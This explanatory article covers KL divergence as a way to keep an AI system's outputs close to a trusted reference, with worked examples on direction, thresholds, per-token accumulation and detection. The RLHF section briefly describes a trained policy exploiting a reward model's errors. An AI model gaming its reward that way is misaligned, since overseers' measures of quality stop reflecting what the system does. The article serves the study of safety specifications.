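# Kullback-Leibler divergence as a measure of closeness to a reference distribution in AI safety specifications

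## Safety specifications and reference distributions

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, from information theory, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. AI safety researchers use it to require that a system's outputs stay statistically close to those of a source that people already accept, such as a human demonstrator or an earlier model that passed its safety tests. The system's distribution is written P, and the accepted source's distribution, called the reference distribution, is written Q. The divergence D(P‖Q) is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as P puts more probability on outputs that are rare under Q. Natural logarithms give the result in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

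### From a prompt to a distribution

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the software that runs it usually draws one at random. The possible answers and their probabilities, which sum to one, are the model's distribution over outputs for that prompt. The distribution changes with the prompt, so "the system's distribution" is shorthand for a family of distributions, one per input.

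Nobody could write out such a list for paragraphs of text, and the model never computes it in full. It works token by token, a token being a word, a part of a word or a single character. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary; the software draws one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities at each step, as Lambert (2026) sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens:

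P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Suppose one model assigns the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, so the whole reply has a probability of 0.09. If a second model assigns them 0.5, 0.02 and 0.9, the reply's probability is 0.009. The density ratio is 10 and its logarithm is about 2.3 nats, all of which comes from the second token. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the log ratio for a response of any length is the sum of the log ratios at its tokens. Anyone who can run both models can compute it.

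In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions over others, this kind of object is called a policy. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In Lambert's simplest example, a thermostat, the situation is the room temperature and the actions are turning the heater on or off. One possible policy turns the heater on with probability 1 whenever the room is below 70°F. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

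Most readers will have met such policies through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that produced ChatGPT. Engineers start with a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it to follow instructions by imitating example answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the reward model saves human labour because people judge only a sample of answers and it scores the rest. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes a later addition that rewards answers in domains such as mathematics, where a program can check them.

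The reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, the quality that the designers want, and the two can differ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained only to maximise the learned score may exploit the reward model's errors. The usual countermeasure is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy.

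### Why "harm" resists a formula

A safety specification is a mathematical statement of a property that a system must satisfy to count as safe. It is stricter than a KL penalty, which is a training device. Safety specifications are central to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which calls for AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees. The paper combines the specification with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier, which produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it does.

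Some safety properties are easy to write down, such as a DNA synthesiser being provably unable to make certain pathogens. It is harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box network. "Harm" is also vague, because people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed at all.

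A specification that replaces harm with a measurable proxy is subject to Goodhart's law, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. A measure that tracks harm under normal conditions may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure. Proxy rewards have the same problem, and moving the proxy from the reward into the specification does not remove it.

They also distinguish specifications that relate inputs to outputs from specifications that relate inputs to outcomes in the world. Only the second kind needs a world model, but without one the guarantee covers only the system's outputs.

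### Specifying safety by comparison

In a separate line of work, researchers choose a source whose behaviour is acceptable and require the system to behave much like it, instead of defining harm. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) state the principle in the title of their paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed an early version called quantilization. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes an agent that ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10%. The percentage refers to a distribution of actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. Restricting the choice to a tenth of the distribution can raise the probability of any one action at most tenfold. The expected harm from relying on the agent is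 therefore at most ten times the expected harm from relying on the distribution itself, even for kinds of harm nobody foresaw. For the top 1% the factor is 100. How well a quantilizer works depends heavily on the distribution, and quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions already tend to have extreme expected utility.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) state the advantage most generally in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Their algorithm takes several models, some of them possibly malicious, and either returns an output to which enough of them assign roughly similar probabilities or declines to answer. The probability of an unsafe output is at most a chosen factor R times the average probability among the safest models in the group. This bound holds for every prompt and every possible set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to specify that set in advance.

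Of the three common sources for the reference distribution, human demonstrators are the most natural choice, because people have long experience of what other people do. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), on robot learning, models the human's movements in each situation as a bell curve and limits the robot's divergence from it. Under those assumptions, this limits the distance between the robot's average movement and the human's. But nobody can directly observe the probability that a person would write a given paragraph, so it has to be estimated, normally by training a model to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to such a model does not ensure staying close to the people it imitates.

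A pretrained model avoids that difficulty because its probabilities can be computed. It is less trustworthy, though, because it learned to predict text, and plenty of text is harmful. In RLHF, the reference is often this model after instruction training. The third option is an earlier version of the model being trained that has already gone through safety training. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses this reference to check whether further training has made a model less likely to give the safe responses it used to favour. *Two to Tango* (2026) and *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) also measure divergence from the aligned model that their training starts with.

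An accepted earlier version also has some legal standing. Usama and Qadir (2026) point out in *Where Did the Update Go?* that the EU AI Act exempts changes from reassessment if they were predetermined in the original assessment, and that the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices specify future modifications in advance. Both rules assume there is evidence that an update changed only what the developer declared.

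None of these references has to be good at everything. Cohen and colleagues ask only that the trusted policy avoid particular bad outcomes, so even a clumsy or ill-informed policy can serve as the reference if it avoids them.

### What "stay close" leaves open

The requirement to "stay close to the reference" can be checked only if it specifies the reference distribution, the measure of distance, the order in which the two distributions enter that measure, the threshold, and the test inputs.

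In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) specify the reference, the measure, the order of its arguments, the threshold, and the cases in which the bound must hold. They want to prevent a model from reproducing a copyrighted work C in its training data, so their reference is a model trained without access to C. The measure is either the KL divergence or its worst-case counterpart, the largest log ratio of the two models' probabilities over all outputs. The system's distribution is the first argument, and the divergence may not exceed k for any prompt or protected work. Other specifications make different choices, and several omit the threshold.

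| Work | Reference | Order | Threshold | Inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vyas and colleagues | Model without access to the protected work | System first | k | Every prompt |
| *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* | Human operator | System first | ε | Every state |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Often the instruction-trained model | System first | None; a penalty with weight β | Training prompts |
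| *Two to Tango*, variant without example responses | Aligned starting model | Reference first | None; a loss | Safety-sensitive prompts |
| *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* | Original aligned model | Reference first | None; a loss | Benign prompts |

The rows without a threshold describe training methods. A penalty or a loss pushes the divergence down, but the developer has to accept whatever value training ends with, and a model can't pass or fail until someone sets a limit. Vyas and colleagues leave the limit to the application, arguing that a poem and an image contain different amounts of protectable content.

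A specification should say whether its reference distribution stays fixed. If a developer compares each new version only with the one just before it, the system can drift far from its starting point while each measured divergence stays small. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on adapting robot-control models, shows that if a normal distribution of constant width shifts by the same amount in the same direction at every update, its divergence from the starting point grows with the square of the number of updates. At 0.02 nats per update, ten updates put the system 2 nats from where it began.

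A specification can use a measure other than KL divergence. Usama and Qadir count the inputs on which an updated model makes a different decision from the deployed one, which is easier to explain to a regulator. Across 256 trained variants, the share of changed decisions outside the declared scope had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the KL divergence on the same inputs, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the variants identically. The order of the distributions in KL divergence matters because D(P‖Q) averages over the system's outputs and D(Q‖P) averages over the reference's outputs.

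The inputs on which the divergence is measured are probably the easiest part of a specification to get wrong. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) compares methods of training a small model to refuse harmful requests, one of which uses a KL penalty to the starting model. The researchers added an instruction to behave safely to every training request and removed it for testing. The penalty therefore measured closeness only when the instruction was present, and it sets no limit on how far the model may move in chats without it.

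Even with the right inputs, an average can hide large divergences on a few of them. For example, a mean divergence of 0.05 nats over 1,000 prompts is compatible with perfect agreement on 990 of them and a divergence of 5 nats on each of the other ten. Entesari and Fazlyab prove the general point for safety degradation, and they limit the fraction of safety examples that may get worse by more than a set amount. In their main experiments, the limit is 5%.

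### The inference behind the requirement

Keeping a system close to the reference is meant to ensure that the system will rarely do what the reference rarely does. This is easiest to see with the worst-case measure of Vyas and colleagues. If the log ratio is at most 2 nats for every output, the system is at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the reference to produce any given output. Summing over outputs gives the same bound for any set of them. If the reference produces a kind of response once in a million draws, the system produces it with a probability of at most 7.4 in a million. The ordinary KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so it supports a looser version of this bound.

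The inference holds only if the bad output is rare under the reference for that particular input. Vyas and colleagues consider a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. The reference will comply, so the system may too. They find this reasonable for copyright and compare it to pasting text into a word processor. It is harder to accept for safety, because if the reference complies with a cleverly worded request, the system is free to do the same. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has the same limitation and will produce unsafe outputs for a prompt if all the models do.

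A per-prompt bound also guarantees little when a user sends many prompts. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition of Vyas and colleagues and still enable verbatim copying, because the definition protects against a single prompt that is independent of the training data but not against a series of such prompts.

For robots, a safety specification also has to connect the policy's outputs to their physical outcomes. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* cautions that keeping a policy near its pretrained behaviour does not guarantee anything about collisions, forces or joint limits without further assumptions about the controller and the environment.

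## How the divergence is defined and what "information loss" means

As a formula, the KL divergence is a weighted sum of log ratios. An output that is twice as likely under P as under Q has a log ratio of ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that is half as likely has −0.69. Weighting each log ratio by the output's probability under P gives the average:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over every possible output y. Hazewinkel's encyclopedia entry *Kullback-Leibler information* gives the same formula with natural logarithms. Texts on coding usually use base-2 logarithms, which only changes the unit from nats to bits.

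### A worked example

Suppose a medical chatbot has three possible replies, A, B and C, to a question about a dose. The system and the reference give them with these probabilities:

| Reply | P | Q | P/Q | ln(P/Q) | P × ln(P/Q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.336 | 0.2355 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | −0.405 | −0.0811 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.0693 |

The last column adds up to 0.0851 nats, or about 0.123 bits. B and C contribute negative amounts because the system gives those replies less often than the reference does. They make up 30% of the system's replies, so anyone who estimates the divergence by averaging the log ratios of sampled replies will find that about 30% of those ratios are negative. With 100 sampled replies, the standard error in this example is about 0.04 nats, almost half the divergence.

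For continuous outputs, such as the movements of a robot arm, an integral replaces the sum and probability densities replace the probabilities. If P and Q are bell curves of equal width, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, with distance measured in standard deviations. The squaring explains why robot policies that shift in the same direction at every update drift rapidly, as described earlier.

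### Zero probabilities

The formula needs a rule for outputs that one of the distributions never produces. If P(y) is zero, the term counts as zero, because p × ln p approaches zero as p does. If Q(y) is zero and P(y) is not, the divergence is infinite. QuantEcon's lecture *Statistical Divergence Measures* states that for the divergence to be finite, Q must give positive probability to every output that P does.

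If the reference never gives reply C, a system that gives it even once in a million times has an infinite divergence and exceeds any finite limit. A finite limit therefore bans every output to which the reference assigns zero probability. Language models rarely assign zero probability, because the function that converts their internal scores into probabilities gives every token a positive value. Zeros can appear when sampling software discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. A developer who applies that cut-off to the reference but not to the system may find an infinite divergence between two models that behave almost identically.

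### Why the divergence is never negative

In the example, the positive term for A outweighs the negative terms for B and C, so their sum is positive. Gibbs' inequality guarantees that D(P‖Q) is never negative and that it equals zero only if P and Q are identical.

The proof needs one fact about logarithms. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. (On a graph, the line x − 1 touches the logarithm's curve at that point and lies above it everywhere else.) Let x be Q(y)/P(y), for each output that P can produce. Multiplying by P(y) and adding up gives

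−D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( Q(y) / P(y) ) ≤ Σ ( Q(y) − P(y) ) ≤ 0

The last step holds because P's probabilities over these outputs sum to one, while Q's sum to at most one. Since −D is at most zero, D is at least zero. D is zero only if every ratio x equals 1, which means the two distributions match on every output.

For a safety specification, this means that deviations can't cancel. If a system overproduces one kind of reply, underproducing another doesn't bring the divergence back to zero, and a divergence limit of zero would require the system to match the reference exactly.

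### Extra code length

Data compression offers one way to interpret the divergence. A good code uses short codewords for common messages, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. Under the best possible code, an output of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an output of probability 1/2 takes one bit and an output of probability 1/4 takes two. Information theorists call this the output's surprisal.

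Suppose an engineer builds the best code for the reference and uses it to store the system's replies. Reply A takes 1 bit, B takes 1.74 and C takes 2.32. Weighted by how often the system gives each reply, the average is 1.280 bits. A code built for the system itself would average 1.157 bits, which is the entropy of P and the lowest average any code can reach. The difference, 0.123 bits or 0.085 nats per reply, is the KL divergence. Over 10,000 replies, the engineer stores about 1,230 bits more than necessary. A reference page from Monash University describes the divergence as the expected extra message length per item from using a code based on the wrong distribution.

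A single codeword must be a whole number of bits, but fractional lengths such as 1.74 bits make sense because arithmetic coding encodes a whole sequence at once. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) notes that for long sequences this method comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum. Greene also shows that the "code built for Q" is practical when Q is a language model, because an arithmetic coder can use the model's next-token probabilities to compress text. A developer could estimate the divergence by compressing a batch of the system's transcripts twice, once with the reference model's probabilities and once with the system's own, and taking the average difference in size.

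### Evidence about the source

The divergence entered statistics through *On information and sufficiency* (Kullback and Leibler, 1951), which generalised the definition of information that Claude Shannon had published in 1948. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Kullback and Leibler were working on discrimination, the problem of deciding which of two populations a sample came from. They measured the evidence in a single observation by the log of its likelihood ratio, the same log ratio as in the table above.

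Suppose an auditor has a log of replies and starts with even odds on whether the system or the reference wrote them. Each reply A multiplies the odds in favour of the system by 1.4, each B by two thirds and each C by a half. After A, A, B, A, C the odds are 0.91 to 1, so the auditor has learned almost nothing from five replies. But if the system did write the log, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by 0.085 nats per reply, which is the divergence. The expected total reaches 4.6 nats, equivalent to odds of 100 to 1, after about 54 replies. At a divergence of 0.01 nats per reply, it would take about 460.

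This use of the divergence predates its name. In *Stochastics*, a history of information theory in Hungary, Csiszár credits the statistician Abraham Wald with the first essential use of the divergence, in sequential analysis. Wald's tests keep collecting observations until the evidence crosses a threshold, and the divergence largely determines how long that takes.

Stein's lemma relates the divergence to error rates. Suppose the auditor has n independent replies and requires a test that recognises the system's replies 95% of the time. A false alarm occurs when the test attributes the reference's replies to the system. For the best test, the probability of a false alarm eventually shrinks at the rate e^(−n × D(P‖Q)), and this rate is the same if the auditor requires 80% or 99% recognition instead. At a divergence of 0.085 nats, about 27 additional replies cut the false-alarm probability by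 a factor of ten.

The lemma describes how fast the false-alarm probability falls in long logs, but it estimates that probability poorly in short ones. For 100 replies, the exponent alone gives 0.02%, while approximating the total evidence by a bell curve gives about 0.5%.

Closeness to the reference and difficulty of detection are therefore the same property. A small divergence reassures a developer that the system behaves like the source people trust, but it also means that anyone checking whether the model has changed will need many outputs to tell.

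### What is lost, and by whom

Textbooks often describe D(P‖Q) as the information lost when Q is used to approximate P. The phrase fits statistical modelling, where P is the process that generates the data and Q is a simplified model of it. Someone who relies on the model predicts the data less well than someone who knows the process. QuantEcon calls this shortfall "excess surprise", which is the average surprisal of the data under Q minus its average surprisal under P.

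In a safety specification, D(P‖Q) treats the reference Q as an approximation of the system's output distribution P. A reader might expect the reverse, because the reference is the trusted distribution, but the outputs actually come from the system. The information loss is incurred by an observer who assumes that they come from the reference.

Such observers are common. For example, a developer may have written a risk assessment after studying the reference and now apply it to the system because the two are supposed to be close. In the chatbot example, an observer who knows the system's true probabilities has an average surprisal of 0.802 nats per reply, while one who predicts with the reference's probabilities has 0.887. The difference of 0.085 nats is the extra average surprisal from continuing to treat the system as if it were the reference. The system itself loses no information, and its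 text is no less informative than before.

Statisticians sometimes call the same quantity "information gain", because an observer who switches from the reference's probabilities to the system's own regains the information lost by assuming the wrong ones. Csiszár lists that name alongside "relative entropy", another name for it that is common in physics and mathematics.

The divergence does not measure harm, because its formula uses only the probabilities of outputs, not their content. In this it follows Shannon's view of information, which Csiszár describes as something measurable "without regard to meaning". The calculation for the medical chatbot, for example, did not require knowing the contents of A, B and C.

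Suppose that C recommends a lethal dose, while A and B are harmless. The reference then gives the lethal answer 20% of the time and the system 10%, so the system is safer. If A is the lethal answer instead of C, the reference gives it 50% of the time and the system 70%. The divergence is 0.085 nats in both cases, because relabelling the outputs only changes the order of the terms in the sum.

A system that never gives the lethal answer is a more awkward case. If C is again lethal and the system splits its replies between A and B in the same proportions as the reference, with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, its divergence is ln(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats. A specification with a budget of 0.1 nats would reject this system but accept the one that recommends a lethal dose 70% of the time when A is lethal.

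The example is deliberately unfavourable to the method, since nobody should choose a reference that gives lethal advice in a fifth of its replies. A good reference leaves little room for improvement on dangerous outputs, so penalising improvement does little harm. But the example shows that the requirement has no standard of safety other than the chosen reference. A developer who wants to penalise only changes for the worse has to add a judgement about which outputs are worse, as Entesari and Fazlyab do when they check whether a model has become less likely to give safe responses.

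### From tokens to whole texts

Anyone can compute the divergence by hand when there are three possible replies, but the sum over all possible paragraphs has far too many terms. The chain rule makes the problem manageable by splitting the divergence of a text into contributions from its tokens.

Recall that the log ratio of a text is the sum of the log ratios at its tokens. For two tokens:

ln [ P(y₁, y₂) / Q(y₁, y₂) ] = ln [ P(y₁) / Q(y₁) ] + ln [ P(y₂ | y₁) / Q(y₂ | y₁) ]

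Now average both sides over texts that the system writes. The left side becomes the divergence of the whole text. The first term on the right becomes the divergence between the two distributions of the first token. For the remaining term, hold the first token fixed and average over the second, which gives the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. Then average the result over the first tokens that the system produces. Repeating the argument for T tokens gives

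D(P‖Q) = Σ E_P [ D( P(· | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ‖ Q(· | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T

where E_P stands for the average over text written by the system. In words, the divergence of a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens.

Because the divergence is averaged over the system's own texts, sharp disagreement in situations the system seldom reaches adds little to the total. Suppose the system starts a text with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, while the reference uses them 80% and 20% of the time. The first token then contributes 0.037 nats. The two models agree on everything after "Yes", but after "No" the system chooses evenly between two continuations, while the reference picks the first 90% of the time. The divergence after "No" is 0.511 nats. Only a tenth of the system's texts start with "No", so this disagreement adds 0.051 nats, for a total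 of 0.088.

The chain rule also gives a practical way to estimate the divergence between two language models. A program that runs both models on the same text has their full next-token distributions at every step, so it can calculate each token's divergence exactly and needs sampling only for the average over texts.

Small differences at each token add up over a text. If the divergence averages 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats. A single token shifts the auditor's odds by about 1% on average, but over the full response the log of the density ratio averages 10, which corresponds to a ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The auditor can therefore usually tell from one response which model wrote it.

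A divergence budget must specify the unit of text it applies to. A limit of 0.01 nats is loose for each token but extremely tight for a whole long response. A per-response budget becomes stricter as responses get longer because the same total covers more tokens, while a per-token budget lets longer responses move further from the reference overall. The total, like an average over prompts, can hide where the difference lies. Ten nats could come from slight changes in style throughout a response or from a few large changes, including one to the number in a dose.

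### What happens to the divergence after processing

People usually judge a classifier's verdicts, a summary or the effects of an answer rather than raw text distributions. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same processing to the outputs of both sources can never increase the divergence between them. QuantEcon explains that garbling data can't make the two sources easier to tell apart.

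The inequality follows from applying the chain rule to the pair (y, z), where z is the result of processing the output y. Starting with y, the chain rule gives the divergence of y plus a second term, which is zero because the processing is identical for both sources, so z has the same distribution under both once y is known. Starting with z, it gives the divergence of z plus a term that is at least zero by Gibbs' inequality. Both sums equal the divergence of the pair, so the divergence of z is at most that of y.

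In the chatbot example, a classifier that flags only reply C turns the system's distribution into 90% unflagged and 10% flagged, against 80% and 20% for the reference. The divergence drops from 0.085 to 0.037 nats. If the classifier flags only A, the divergence is 0.082 nats. A limit on the divergence of the texts therefore also applies to the verdicts of every harm classifier, including ones that nobody has built. Bounds on the probability of rare harmful outputs rely on this fact. A small divergence between verdicts does not imply a small divergence between texts, because a classifier that flags nothing gives a divergence of zero between any two systems.

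The processing can also be whatever the outside world does with a reply. If the consequences of a reply depend only on the reply, and not on which model wrote it, then the distributions of consequences are no further apart than the distributions of replies. This bound requires no detailed model of the world, but it only compares outcomes with the reference's outcomes and does not show how good those are. The condition is easy to break. If a doctor double-checks every dose the old model suggests but trusts the new one, identical replies can have quite different consequences.

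### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Machine learning papers report KL divergence less often than two related quantities, cross-entropy and perplexity, which measure how well a model predicts text it did not generate. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Cross-entropy, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token in the test text, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy.

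If the text comes from the reference Q and the system P has to predict it, the expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of Q + D(Q‖P)

The second part is the forward KL, which puts the reference first. (Papers on language models often swap the letters. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), for example, uses P for the true distribution and Q for the model.) The entropy of Q depends only on the source of the text, so training can't change it. Training a model to imitate text by minimising cross-entropy therefore minimises the forward KL from the source to the model.

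With the chatbot's numbers, the entropy of Q is 1.030 nats and the forward KL is 0.092, slightly more than the 0.085 in the other direction. The cross-entropy is 1.122 nats, which gives a perplexity of 3.07. Predicting the reference's replies with Q itself would give a perplexity of 2.80, and assigning equal probability to each of the three replies would give exactly 3. The system's distribution therefore predicts the reference's replies slightly worse than a uniform guess does.

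Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it can make large differences between texts look small. A rise of 0.01 nats per token increases perplexity by only 1%, which would hardly show on a chart, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats. Averages can also hide wrong predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves that if a compact language model of the standard type predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which its perplexity is very low and its prediction is wrong.

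OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people and suggests perplexity as the measure, following Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In that proposal, low perplexity indicates a capable model, whereas a KL requirement concerns how closely a system matches a source that people trust.

A perplexity score can't replace a divergence when the reference is a group of people, because nobody knows the exact entropy of human writing. Suppose one model has a cross-entropy of 1.12 nats per token on a large sample of human text and another has 1.08. The unknown entropy is the same for both, so the second model is closer to the writers by about 0.04 nats per token in forward KL. But the scores alone aren't enough to determine whether its remaining divergence from them is 0.01 nats per token or 0.5.

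## Why the order of the two distributions matters

For the medical chatbot, the divergence was 0.085 nats with the system first (D(P‖Q), the reverse KL) and 0.092 nats with the reference first (D(Q‖P), the forward KL). The values are close because the distributions are similar and both sources give all three replies. If only one source gives a particular reply, one value can be infinite while the other stays near zero.

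### Adding a behaviour and dropping one

Suppose an assistant advises the operators of a chemical plant. When asked about a pressure reading, it recommends disabling an alarm in 1% of its replies, which the reference never does. Its other replies keep their relative proportions, so each is 0.99 times as likely as under the reference. The reverse KL is infinite because it contains the term 0.01 × ln(0.01/0). The forward KL averages over the reference's replies, which never include the recommendation. Every log ratio in that average is −ln 0.99, so the forward KL is about 0.01 nats.

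Now suppose that the reference warns of a possible fault in 1% of its replies to this question and the assistant never does. The values swap, so the reverse KL is 0.01 nats and the forward KL is infinite. The table also gives the values for "once in a million" instead of "never", which is more realistic for a language model.

| System gives the reply | Reference gives it | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
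| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of the time | Never | Infinite | 0.010 |
| 1% of the time | Once in a million | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Never | 1% of the time | 0.010 | Infinite |
| Once in a million | 1% of the time | 0.010 | 0.082 |

When the rare reply has a probability of one in a million, the larger divergence is only about eight times the smaller. Making that reply another thousand times rarer adds just 0.069 nats to the larger divergence, so it grows slowly towards infinity.

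The reverse KL stays low even when a system drops a lot of what the reference does. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, calculates it exactly for a reference that mixes several separate kinds of output. A system that reproduces one kind perfectly and drops the rest has a reverse KL of −ln w, where w is that kind's share of the reference's outputs. Dropping a tenth of the reference's outputs therefore gives a reverse KL of 0.105 nats, and dropping half gives 0.693, whatever the lost outputs were. The forward KL stays just as low when a system adds new behavior, and is 0.105 nats if the system devotes a tenth of its replies to things the reference never does.

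### Choosing a direction

A specification should limit the reverse KL if it is meant to keep out new harmful behaviour, and the forward KL if it is meant to preserve safeguards such as fault warnings or refusals. The plant assistant needs both limits, because bad advice and a missing warning can each cause an accident.

A limit on the forward KL preserves an imperfect reference's rare mistakes along with its rare warnings, so it makes sense only where the reference's rare outputs are worth keeping. For example, if the reference recommends disabling the alarm in 1% of its replies, a system that never does so but otherwise matches the reference has an infinite forward KL but a reverse KL of only 0.01 nats.

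"Rare" here means rare for a given input. Suppose faults occur in 1% of situations and the reference always warns of them. If a system stays silent during a fault, its reverse KL for that input is infinite, because the reference never stays silent there. A lost warning leaves the reverse KL small only if the reference itself rarely warns for that input. With a reliable reference and a test set that includes faults, a developer can catch missing warnings with the reverse KL alone.

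Sometimes the available data determine which order can be used. As Lambert explains, the forward KL averages over samples from the target distribution and the reverse KL over samples from the model. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that training on the reverse KL also requires the target's probabilities. Human demonstrators supply only samples, so the reverse KL can't be used to train on their demonstrations. Zucchet and Linderman also mention a paper that reports using the reverse KL although its code uses the forward KL, so an auditor should check the code as well as the documentation.

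### One bell curve and two peaks

Textbooks illustrate the asymmetry by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, or modes. Suppose human drivers pass an obstacle 3 metres to its left half the time and 3 metres to its right the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 metre on each side. A robot's policy is a single bell curve, and training can adjust its centre and width.

*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes the best fits. Minimising the forward KL puts the curve at the overall average and gives it the total variance of the target. Minimising the reverse KL makes the curve settle on one peak, with a similar width to that peak. For the obstacle, the values in nats are:

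| Robot's policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centred 3 metres to the right, standard deviation 1 metre | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Centred on the obstacle, standard deviation 3.2 metres | 0.94 | 0.46 |

This is why the reverse KL is usually called "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering". Covering both peaks is dangerous here because the robot's most likely path leads straight into the obstacle, where its probability density is about 28 times the human drivers'. The mode-seeking robot drives safely, but it no longer passes on the left, which matters if something blocks the right.

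*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the mass-covering idea to ordinary training on text. That training minimises a forward KL, so the model must give some probability to every sequence in its data. This broad spread of probability lets it write valid sentences that nobody has written before, but also sentences that no one in the training data would have written.

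### Does the picture fit language models?

The bell curve can match only one of the peaks because it has only one itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the textbook picture depends on this restriction. The divergence in either direction is zero only when the two distributions match, so a model flexible enough to have many peaks can reproduce the target under either. Zucchet and Linderman add that when the model is close to the target, training changes it in the same way under both directions. The choice of direction matters when the model starts far from the target or can't reproduce it.

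Zucchet and Linderman study distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. A model's entropy is higher when it spreads its probability over more tokens. After forward KL training has converged, the student's average entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining divergence. For ordinary text training, this implies that a model's entropy should equal its cross-entropy on the training data, and the OLMo 2 models come close to that. Pretrained models therefore tend to err by assigning too much probability to text unlike their data, not by being overconfident.

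The reverse KL has no such guarantee. In a toy model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, it lowered the student's entropy until the task became too hard, and then raised it. In another test, a real student model with 0.6 billion parameters learned mathematics from three larger teachers. The forward KL raised its entropy and the reverse KL lowered it, whichever model wrote the training texts. Changing the direction had two to three times as much effect as changing who wrote the texts. Each curve comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same for all three teachers. The textbook picture is therefore a fair guide for a student that can't fully match its teacher.

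### Loss of diversity when training adds a reward

Models trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty often produce fewer kinds of answer. Researchers disagree about the cause. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that the reverse KL is to blame because it is mode-seeking and reinforces the first high-scoring answer that training finds. Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also fault the reverse KL and replace it with a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty that makes the model rehearse its original answers. On mathematics and database queries, this reduced forgetting and improved accuracy for single attempts and for the best of several.

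GX-Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the objective itself. With a reverse KL penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the penalty's weight. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at a common setting of β = 0.001 the higher-reward answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. If their rewards are equal, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference, so an unusual correct answer stays less likely than a common one. A forward KL penalty doesn't remove this second problem.

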